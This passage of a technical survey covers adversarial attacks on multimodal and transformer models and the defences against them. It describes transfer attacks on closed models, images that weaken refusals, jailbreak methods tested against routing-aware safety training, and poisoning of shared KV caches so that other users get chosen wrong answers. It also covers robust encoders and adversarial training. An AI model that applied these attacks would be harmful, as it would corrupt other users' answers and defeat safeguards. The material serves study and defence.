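Newer models were not consistently safer. The new attack succeeded less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on 3.5 Flash (77.6%). *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a similar attack that succeeded on 69.2% of images with Claude 4.6 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7.

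These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues asked each model to describe both the altered image and the target image. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 counted as a success. Two descriptions can reach that score when they share a main subject but differ in many details. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.9 to another attack of this type, which succeeded on closed models only about 3% to 15% of the time.

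The attacker thus influences how the model describes the image, but with much less control over the exact words than in the white-box attack on PaliGemma 2. The model only had to describe images in these tests, so the results don't show how often such an image would change the answer to "should I stop or go?"

The budget of 16/255 also matters, because Mei and colleagues found that transfer attacks of this kind often worked poorly with much smaller changes. But an attacker may not need a new optimisation for every image. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that steers many images towards one target, and tests it on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

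### Training a more robust encoder

Because so many models reuse CLIP, a more robust version of its encoder could protect them all. Schlarmann and colleagues trained one with a method called FARE. For each training image $x$, it minimises

$$L_{FARE}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{orig}(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{orig}$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ is the new one and $z$ is an altered image. PGD looks for the permitted change that moves the embedding furthest, and training then pulls that embedding back to the original encoder's output for the clean image. An altered red light should therefore get nearly the same vector as the unaltered one.

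This training needs no labels and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Developers can use the new encoder in LLaVA without retraining the projection or the language model, because its outputs stay close to those of the old one. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify ImageNet pictures correctly under attack, which can distort its vectors for other images.

The table gives results for LLaVA with each encoder, and for CLIP classification averaged over 13 datasets not used in training. The budget in the first column is the one used in training, and all the attacks use a budget of 4/255.

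| Encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 54.2% | 31.9% |

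With a training budget of 4/255, FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions by about 6 points and CLIP's classification accuracy by 12 points. It was about as robust as TeCoA but reduced ordinary performance less. The attack still cut LLaVA's captioning score and question-answering accuracy by more than half.

FARE did better when the attacker wanted the model to output an exact sentence. With 10,000 steps and perturbations of up to 4/255, this attack succeeded in all 150 attempts on LLaVA with the original encoder and in none of 150 with a FARE encoder trained at the same perturbation limit. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

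The robust encoder also helped against images meant to weaken refusals. With perturbations of up to 16/255, such images raised the number of harmful replies out of 40 from 12 to 24 for the original LLaVA, but only from 13 to 15 for LLaVA with the FARE encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

Later white-box tests confirmed that FARE helps, but strong attacks still sharply reduced the model's scores. An attacker can compute gradients through FARE's encoder just as through the original, so these tests attack the defence directly. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) retrained FARE at a higher image resolution and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training. Its average captioning score fell from 87.6 on clean images to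 39.0 under an attack that used a single reference caption. A stronger attack, which used several captions and retried the images where earlier attempts had failed, reduced the score to 13.0, compared with 1.1 for the original CLIP.

The attack towards chosen captions also largely succeeded at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and Malik and colleagues describe FARE's resistance at lower budgets as only partial. These findings are less favourable to FARE than the result of zero successes in 150 attempts.

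Malik and colleagues attribute these limits to FARE's requirement that the new vectors stay close to CLIP's. They instead trained LLaVA to work with an encoder of the same size that had been adversarially trained on web-scale image and text data. This version scored 96.1 on clean images and 41.6 under the stronger attack. The encoder's adversarial training also used far more data than FARE's, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from dropping the requirement.

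Mei and colleagues found that adversarial images computed on robust encoders transfer better to other models. Publishing a robust encoder may therefore protect the systems that adopt it but make other systems easier to attack.

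## Can an attacker exploit expert routing or stored keys and values?

The attacks described so far change the text or image in the request that the model answers. But many servers process different users' requests together, or store one user's intermediate results to speed up later requests. Either practice can let one person's input affect another's answer, through the router of a mixture-of-experts model or through the KV cache.

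### How one user's tokens displace another's

In a mixture-of-experts model, a feed-forward layer contains several sub-networks called experts. For each token vector $z$, the router computes a score $r_i(z)$ for every expert $E_i$ and selects the set $T_k(z)$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The output is

$$\mathrm{MoE}(z)=\sum_{i\in T_k(z)}g_i(z)\,E_i(z),\qquad g_i(z)=\frac{e^{r_i(z)}}{\sum_{l\in T_k(z)}e^{r_l(z)}}.$$

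With $k=2$ and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the router picks the first two experts and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. It skips the other two, which saves computation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer and $k=2$, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token.

Some systems limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The limit is

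$$B_e=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{kCN}{n}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $n$ is the number of experts and $C$ sets the spare capacity. At $C=1$, the experts have just enough room for all the tokens if the load is spread evenly.

Suppose Ana and Ben each send two tokens to a model with two experts, $k=1$ and $C=1$, so each expert accepts two tokens. The layer assigns experts in batch order, and Ana comes first. Both of her tokens go to expert 1. Ben's first token also scores highest for expert 1, which is now full. Depending on the system, the layer either sends his token to expert 2, which suits it less well, or drops it, so that its vector passes to the next step without any expert's contribution. If one of Ana's tokens had gone to expert 2, expert 1 would have had room for Ben's token, so his answer can depend on what Ana wrote.

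Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this dependence to attack Mixtral. The victim's prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the model's most likely next tokens were "2", at 25.9%, and "1", at about 20%. The attacker supplied the seven other prompts in the batch. A random search changed some of their tokens at each step and kept the changes that narrowed the gap between the two answers. After 60 steps, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and displaced the victim's only token there, and "1" became the most likely answer.

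The victim's prompt was easy to disrupt because the two answers started only about six percentage points apart. The attacker also had to supply every other request in the batch, put the victim's last and read the model's output scores for it. The attack failed when Hayes and colleagues put the victim's prompt first. Coming first does not give complete protection when $k=2$, because the layer assigns all tokens' first choices before any second choices, so the attacker's first choices can still take a place that the victim's second choice needed.

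The attack also requires a tight capacity limit. It worked at $C=0.8$ and $C=1.6$ but failed at $C=2$ and above. Mixtral has no such limit by default and was not vulnerable until Hayes and colleagues added one. Randomising the batch order, or choosing experts at random in proportion to their weights, also stopped the random search, but neither is guaranteed to stop a stronger search. Removing the limit does stop the attack, but it makes the use of memory and computation less efficient.

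Hayes and colleagues believe that many deployed models combine limited capacity with order-dependent routing, but they don't estimate how many and say the practical risk is unclear. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a related method that uses limited capacity to recover another user's prompt instead of changing the answer.

### Safety training that takes routing into account

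Routing also matters when the attacker is a user seeking a harmful answer from the model. Studies from 2026 found that refusal often depends on a small share of the experts and that a prompt can influence which experts the router selects. However, *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found no single mechanism that controls refusal.

This dependence can make ordinary safety training less effective than it looks. Training a model to refuse may only change the router so that it sends harmful requests to experts that already refuse. The experts that helped produce harmful answers then stay largely unchanged, and a new jailbreak may reach them again. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method called RASA to prevent this.

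RASA starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses the plain version and complies with the jailbroken one. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, the method computes

$$\Delta_{l,e}=P(\text{active}\mid\text{jailbroken})-P(\text{active}\mid\text{refused}).$$

RASA compares the share of tokens each expert handles in jailbroken prompts with its share in refused ones. An expert that handles 30% of the tokens in the jailbroken prompts and 10% in the refused ones has a difference of 0.2. RASA selects the experts with the largest differences, about 10% to 15% of each layer, and then alternates between two training steps. In the first, it trains only those experts to refuse while the router stays frozen. In the second, it freezes the experts and trains the router to route a jailbroken prompt much like its plain version.

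Liang and colleagues tested whether the experts had really changed by forcing the trained models to use the original model's expert choices while reading each prompt. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts on OLMoE, a small open model, that produced no harmful answer.

| Jailbreak method | Untrained model | Ordinary training | With original routing | RASA | With original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
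| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

After ordinary training, restoring the old routing lowered the safety score by 38 to 46 points, so much of the protection came from rerouting. The training had still improved the experts somewhat, since the model remained safer than before training. After RASA, restoring the old routing lowered the score by only four to six points. Restoring the original weights of the experts that RASA had selected reduced its safety score from 100% to 31%, while restoring those of an equal number of random experts left it at 92%.

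Liang and colleagues also designed an adaptive white-box attack, which searches for tokens that make the model comply while avoiding the retrained experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on OLMoE before retraining, 60% after ordinary training and 12% after RASA. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack on one small model.

RASA's protection also depends on which jailbreaks it trains on. A version of Qwen3-30B trained only on persuasion resisted persuasion every time but never resisted FlipAttack. When trained on all three methods, the model resisted each one every time, but the share of harmless questions it refused rose from 5% to 24%. Ordinary training made models refuse 50% to 97% of such questions. Against an attacker who adapted over several turns of conversation, an extended version of RASA raised the safety score only from 20% to between 45% and 55%.

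### When stored keys and values are exact

Servers can keep the KV cache after a reply and use it for another request.

This is safe for the answer if the two requests begin with exactly the same tokens. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its vector in layer $l$ has the form

$$h_i^{(l)}=F^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\ldots,h_i^{(l-1)}\big).$$

The keys and values of the first $S$ tokens therefore depend only on those tokens at every layer. If two requests share these tokens, the server can reuse the stored keys and values, which is called prefix caching. Recomputing them would give the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences, so an attacker who sends the same opening text can only store the vectors that the victim's request would have produced anyway.

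Prefix caching doesn't help when the same passage appears after different text, which often happens when an assistant retrieves a company document to answer a question. Newer systems therefore reuse a passage's keys and values wherever it appears, which researchers call position-independent reuse. The reused keys and values come from a different context, even though the passage is the same.

Suppose the token "Friday" appears in a passage about opening hours. In the first layer, 75% of its attention goes to itself, with a value of $(2,0)$, and 25% goes to the text before the passage. If that earlier text has a value of $(0,4)$, the attention output is $(1.5,1)$. In another request, the earlier text has a value of $(0,-4)$, so the output is $(1.5,-1)$. The next layer computes the key and value of "Friday" from these different outputs. If a server stores the key and value from the first request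 and reuses them in the second, they carry the influence of text that the second request does not contain.

Reusing stored vectors causes errors even without an attacker. In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused stored vectors for 30% of the context in a question-answering test, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73% to 58%. Systems such as CacheBlend limit the loss by recomputing some of the vectors in the new context. Recomputing 10% of the reused tokens raised accuracy to 68%.

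### Attackers who can write to the cache

The most direct attack changes the stored keys and values. The attacker must compromise a server, gain access to a stored cache, or intercept the keys and values as they move between pieces of hardware. Someone with that access may be able to do damage in simpler ways, but changing the cache leaves the prompt and the model's weights intact, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

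Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, changed stored keys by adding random noise, rotating them or setting them to zero. If an attacker adds a vector $\delta_j$ to key $k_j$, the attention logit of a query $q$ changes by

$$|\Delta b_j|=\frac{|q\cdot\delta_j|}{\sqrt{d_k}}\le\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert\delta_j\rVert}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

If the query has length 16 and $d_k=64$, changing a key by a vector of length 1 can move its logit by at most 2. An increase of 2 multiplies the key's attention weight relative to that of an unchanged key by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

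Strong perturbations reduced accuracy by more than 23% on SST-2, the film-review task. On SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, the F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) fell from 77.4 to 7.2. The drop may be larger on SQuAD because copying an exact phrase depends on attending to the right few tokens. These attacks make the model's answers worse but don't control what it outputs instead.

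In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) tried to control the topic of a model's reply by replacing part of its cache with keys and values from another text. They asked four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to explain espresso brewing. Partway through the reply, they overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache with keys and values that the same model had computed for a text about the life cycle of a star.

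The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, and in all 64 the attacker had overwritten every layer. The design of the experiment implies that every layer was overwritten in 108 configurations, so full overwrites succeeded about 59% of the time. Overwriting only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Ganesh and colleagues tested nothing between a quarter and all of the layers, so the share an attacker needs could be anywhere in that range. They also used only one pair of topics.

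Overwriting more of the cache did not always give the attacker more control. In one set of runs on the eight-billion-parameter model, replacing 25% of the positions changed the topic after a long delay, replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and replacing 75% changed the topic at once. Even at 75%, the reply ended with a table about espresso, so the untouched part of the cache still affected the output.

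### Attackers who only supply text

With position-independent reuse, an attacker does not need write access, because the server itself stores vectors that the attacker's text has influenced. In Zhang and colleagues' HijackKV attack, the attacker submits an optimised prefix followed by a passage that other users are likely to need, such as a company's list of common questions. The server stores the passage's keys and values, and reuses them when it finds the same text in a victim's later request. The victim's request does not contain the attacker's prefix, so a filter that scans the request cannot detect it.

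The attacker finds the prefix $p$ on a local model with greedy coordinate search, by minimising

$$L\big(f(X\oplus q\mid \mathcal{C}_p),\,\tilde r\big),$$

where $X$ is the passage, $q$ is the victim's expected question and $\tilde r$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. $\mathcal{C}_p$ contains the passage's keys and values, computed after the prefix. Each test of a candidate prefix therefore simulates both the storage and the later reuse.

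Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three models with about eight billion parameters, using 200 questions from each of four datasets. Hijacked vectors covered 30% of the victim's context. Their headline success rate of 94% matches the average rate at which the answer changed in any way. The attacker's chosen answer appeared about 90% of the time on average in the same tests, and never less than 75%. This stricter measure is more informative, because reuse alone changes some answers. A random prefix of the same length never produced the chosen answer, and a longer passage of plain misinformation produced it 23.5% of the time.

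The attack still worked in harder conditions. Rewording the victim's question left the success rate at 94%. The attack succeeded 53% to 81% of the time when only 10% of the context had hijacked vectors, and 46% to 48% of the time when 2,048 tokens of unrelated text came before the question. Prefixes computed on Llama-3.1-8B produced the chosen answer 35% to 38% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but at most 14% of the time on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

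These tests assume that the attacker's version of the passage reaches the cache first and stays there until the victim needs it. The most popular passages probably have legitimate entries already, while an obscure passage may never be requested again. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the attack to work best on moderately popular material. They did not measure how often an attacker would get an entry into a busy server's cache.

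A more recent attack targets systems that store a model's earlier reasoning to help with later questions. These systems may discard part of the reasoning and keep only a later response, with its keys and values. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) use ordinary chat messages to make the model reason towards a wrong answer and then write a normal-looking response containing that answer. The system discards the misleading reasoning, but the keys and values stored for the response still carry its influence.

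The retained text also contains the wrong answer, which alone could mislead a model. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues compared vectors computed for the same response with and without the misleading reasoning before it. On every dataset, every model gave the wrong answer more often when using the vectors computed after the reasoning.

When the later question was identical to the one used to prepare the attack, the attack's success rate ranged from 40% to 79% on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. In a more realistic test, the system retrieved three stored responses for a new but related question.

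| Model | Science questions (GPQA) | Short programs (MBPP) | Longer programs (BigCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 44% | 28% |
| GLM-4-9B | 22% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 37% | 22% |

The programming results are better evidence than the GPQA results, because an attack succeeded only if the generated code ran and showed a particular unwanted behaviour. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would pick the attacker's target about 25% of the time. The success rates on GPQA are no higher than that, and Zhu and colleagues note that models sometimes chose the target without any poisoned cache.

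The researchers also filled the store with prepared examples for this test. In a separate experiment, a search through the chat interface usually produced suitable pairs of reasoning and response within 20 calls. The retrieval rates therefore do not measure the whole attack, from the first chat message to another user's wrong answer.

Their method beat HijackKV in eight of nine comparisons on identical questions. HijackKV succeeded 2% to 68% of the time in these comparisons, well below its original results. The tasks and stored text differed from those in the original tests, so HijackKV's high success rates on question answering may not extend to other uses.

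### What protects the cache, and at what cost

Recomputing some of the reused vectors is the only countermeasure here with a measured trade-off between protection and overhead. Zhang and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which tokens to recompute. One combines the rules of two existing systems, EPIC and CacheBlend, and the other picks the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. Overhead is given relative to that of the combined rule at 20%.

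| Tokens recomputed | Combined rule: attack success | Cost | Attention rule: attack success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00× | 49.5% | 1.15× |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84× | 35.5% | 2.06× |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63× | 22.5% | 2.97× |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53× | 13.0% | 4.02× |

The attention rule is clearly better when few tokens are recomputed. Recomputing 20% of the tokens with it protects more than recomputing 40% with the combined rule, and takes less computation. Reducing attack success to close to 10% requires recomputing 80% of the tokens, which loses most of the benefit of storing their keys and values. An attacker can also account for recomputation when searching for a prefix, which improved attack success by up to 19% in another test.

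Removing stored vectors helps less. HijackKV still succeeded 79% of the time after two existing defences had each deleted half of the cache. One of these defences deletes entries that receive little attention, but the hijacked entries receive a lot. Methods that compress the cache to save memory also keep the most influential entries, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time against them.

Separate caches for each user would block both text-only attacks between users, because nobody would receive vectors computed from another person's text. The server would have to process a shared document again for each user, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues measured this extra processing. Separate caches would not help if the hostile text were already in the victim's history, for example on a web page that the assistant had read before a trusted document.

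A system could instead compute each passage's keys and values with no text before it, and share only those. Zhang and colleagues say their attack is less applicable to such systems. An attacker's prefix could not influence the stored vectors, but they would still differ from those of a full computation, which could reduce accuracy in ordinary use.

A server could attach a cryptographic code to each stored entry and verify it before use. This integrity check would expose changes made in storage or in transit, but not HijackKV, because the server computed those vectors correctly from the text it received. Zhang and colleagues suggest recomputing some vectors and rejecting an entry if the stored and recomputed versions differ too much. They have not tested this, and a threshold may be hard to set, since ordinary reuse already changes keys by about 50% and values by about 25%.

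Hossain and colleagues tested three defences against corrupted keys: clearing the cache periodically, hiding random entries and averaging attention over time. Running times were 0.69 to 1.08 times that of the undefended model. Accuracy on the two usable models was 60% with each defence and also 60% under attack with no defence. The attack was too mild to do any damage, so the results give no evidence that the defences work.

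For stored reasoning, Zhu and colleagues found that a text classifier flagged only 1% of the retained responses. They propose checking everything that contributed to the stored vectors, including the discarded reasoning, which could reveal the misleading text. They did not test this check or measure its overhead.

The number of deployed systems that are exposed is unknown. Zhang and colleagues report that the commercial platform LMCache offers position-independent reuse and that vLLM, a widely used open-source server, shares caches between users by default. HijackKV needs both features in the same system, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how many systems combine them. Sharing only exact prefixes does not allow the attack, though it can leak information about other users' prompts through response times. Zhu and colleagues tested a research design for storing reasoning and give no figures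 on its commercial use.

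## Does adversarial training work for transformers?

Adversarial training attacks a model while it learns. For each training image, an attack such as PGD looks for a permitted change that raises the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, write this as a minimum over the weights $\theta$ of a maximum over the perturbations $\delta_i$:

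$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

If the attack always found the true maximum, a low training loss would mean that no permitted change to the training images could do much harm. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

Searching for the inner maximum takes a lot of compute because each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass. With a ten-step attack, each batch needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes, including one of each for the weight update. Ordinary training needs only one of each. Mo and colleagues trained for 40 epochs with a ten-step attack, which takes as many passes as 440 epochs of ordinary training.

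A one-step attack reduces the factor from 11 to 2, but the model can learn to exploit the perturbation rather than resist it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained ImageNet models with one-step attacks and found that the models could classify attacked images better than clean ones. They called this label leaking, because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and the model can learn to infer the label from it.

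### What had to change for vision transformers

ViTs are ordinarily trained with strong data augmentation. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S this way, training collapsed. They fixed this by gradually increasing the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, and the model reached 35.5% robust accuracy, tying with a ResNet-50.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that adversarial training worked better without strong augmentation. They worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of tokens. The table shows their ImageNet results under AutoAttack at 4/255 as they changed the recipe one step at a time.

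| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| Budget warm-up added | 72.0% | 29.4% |
| Strong augmentation removed | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Weight decay raised tenfold | 72.3% | 41.8% |

Budget warm-up raises the attacker's limit linearly over the first ten epochs, so halfway through, the attack may change each pixel value by only 2/255. Weight decay keeps the weights small. Removing the strong augmentation helped most. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the attacks already make training so hard that heavily augmented images use up the model's capacity without improving its performance on new images.

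Mo and colleagues identified two other requirements. The first is to start from a model with ordinary pre-training. On CIFAR-10, a ViT trained from random weights could not fit the attacked training images well, and pre-training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K set gave no further benefit.

The second is gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient $g$ of the weights whenever its length exceeds 1:

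$$g\leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right).$$

Without gradient clipping, the gradients of ViT-B and DeiT-S exploded at the start of adversarial training, and both models ended at 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. With clipping, they reached 48.3% and 47.3% respectively on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Clipping improved Swin's accuracy by less than half a percentage point and hardly changed the results for CNNs.

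The recipes differ on augmentation. Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and Mixup, a similar technique, helped ViT-B, and that only RandAugment hurt it. Later work on ImageNet returned to strong augmentation, with training runs of up to 300 epochs, compared with about 100 for Debenedetti and colleagues. The benefit of light augmentation may therefore depend more on short training runs than on the transformer architecture. The problem also isn't limited to models with attention, since the CNN ConvNeXt-T collapsed under the strong recipe too, and reached 44.4% robust accuracy with the light one.

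In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) also replaced the usual linear first layer with a convolutional stem, a short stack of convolutions. They reported that this and changes to the training scheme made both ViTs and ConvNeXts significantly more robust. Their larger runs started from pre-trained weights and used a two-step attack.

Training with one-step attacks remained risky. The largest XCiT that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with FGSM, a one-step attack, was more accurate than the medium-sized one under ten-step PGD (52.2% to 51.5%) but less accurate under the first attack in AutoAttack (46.1% to 47.6%), so its apparent robustness was partly due to PGD being the weaker test. Training it with two steps instead of one raised its accuracy under the full AutoAttack from 43.8% to 47.6%. This failure was mild compared with a full collapse, in which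 a model withstands the one-step attack but its accuracy drops to almost zero under PGD.

### Training on a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the compute needed for adversarial training enough to make it practical on web-scale data. Their method, AdvXL, has two stages. The long first stage uses a one-step attack and shrinks the images to 112×112 pixels, which gives a ViT 49 image patches instead of 196. The short second stage uses full-sized images and a three-step attack. A first-stage image has a quarter of the tokens and needs half as many passes through the model, so it takes roughly an eighth of the compute of a second-stage image.

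The second stage is essential. It raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet from 39.3% to 52.5% under 20-step PGD. Using one attack step instead of three in the second stage lowered the final accuracy to 50.6%, but in the first stage one step worked as well as three.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the image encoder to match each image to its caption. Let $h_i^I$ be the vector for image $i$ and $h_i^T$ the vector that a fixed CLIP text encoder gives its caption, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of $n$ pairs, one half of the loss is

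$$-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{h_i^I\cdot h_i^T/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_i^I\cdot h_j^T/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned temperature. The other half swaps the roles of images and captions. The attack changes pixels so that images match the wrong captions, and training pulls each image back to its own.

More varied data helped even when the amount of training stayed the same. ViT-L/16 reached 54.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet alone and 56.1% with added images from ImageNet-21K. Model size mattered little without the extra data. The larger ViT-H/14 was 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L/16 on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points more robust after a long run on ImageNet-21K. The largest model, a ViT-g/14 with a billion parameters, processed more than five billion training samples and reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier model reached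 59.6% robust accuracy with about a twelfth of the computation.

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (ICCV 2025) reports a similar figure, 71.5% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, using generated training images. It also describes a new problem at this scale, where the training loss oscillates and the model overfits to the attacks.

### Transformers and CNNs at the same budget

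The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet and robust accuracy on the same dataset under AutoAttack at 4/255. The first four rows come from Debenedetti and colleagues, and most of the others come from the comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues.

| Model | Type | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | CNN | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | Transformer | 72.3% | 41.8% |
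| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | Transformer | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | Transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The MeanSparse row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the models on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for this test. MeanSparse modifies a model after adversarial training. In July 2026, the Swin-L in that row led the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on the leaderboard, and no entry was newer than 2024. The leaderboard lags behind published results, since AdvXL's 71.0% would have ranked first.

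Transformers hold the top places in the table, but their lead over modern CNNs of the same size is small. Swin-B is 0.4 points ahead of ConvNeXt-B, and Swin-L is 1.1 points ahead of ConvNeXt-L. The large gaps are between old and new designs and between small and large training sets. Training recipes also differ. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) notes that its robust ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule and with weaker augmentation than its ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin models.

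Wang, Li and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training ViT and ConvNeXt with the same two-stage recipe. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B was more accurate under PGD than ViT-B/16 (54.2% versus 52.5%). With 400 million web images added, ViT-L/16 was more accurate than ConvNeXt-L (62.2% versus 58.5%). This suggests that transformers benefit more from extra data, but ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L about 200 million, so size may explain some of the reversal.

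Which architecture is more robust can also depend on the dataset. Mo and colleagues compared the smallest Swin with a ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ResNet led by 49.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10, but Swin led by 71.8% to 61.0% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Swin's pre-training data included those classes, however. A CNN, a WideResNet with MeanSparse, led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at this budget with 75.3%.

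All these models gain robustness but lose accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these images than published, normally trained models of the same architecture. The three XCiT sizes lost eight to nine points.

### Beyond the training budget

Adversarial training protects a model less as the attacker's perturbations grow beyond the size used in training. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 at 4/255, and its robust accuracy was about zero at 16/255. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained many architectures at only 2/255 and then tested them. The table shows results for two of these models, similar in size, under 20-step PGD.

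| Test budget | ResNet-50 | ViT-Small/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 67.8% |
| 1/255 | 45.3% | 52.1% |
| 2/255 | 31.5% | 36.0% |
| 3/255 | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| 4/255 | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 5/255 | 8.2% | 7.4% |

The ViT's clean accuracy is seven points higher than the other model's, but its lead is gone by a perturbation budget of 4/255. Much of its advantage at small budgets comes from this higher clean accuracy. The two models also had different optimisers and schedules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

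Results vary when the attacker's changes are measured in other ways. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and an $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of their absolute sizes. Both let the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. Swin-B, trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, kept 56.2% accuracy under the attack it had trained on, 47.9% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, and 23.9% at an $\ell_1$ budget of 75. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 kept 70.4% and 46.7% at the same $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets.

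Image size may account for part of AdvXL's lead on these two measures. AdvXL finished its training at 336×336 pixels. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-L at 320×320 pixels instead of 224×224, with no further training at the higher resolution. Its $\ell_2$ accuracy rose from 47.0% to 56.2% and its $\ell_1$ accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%. A bigger image spreads the same total change over more pixels, which makes the attack weaker relative to the image.

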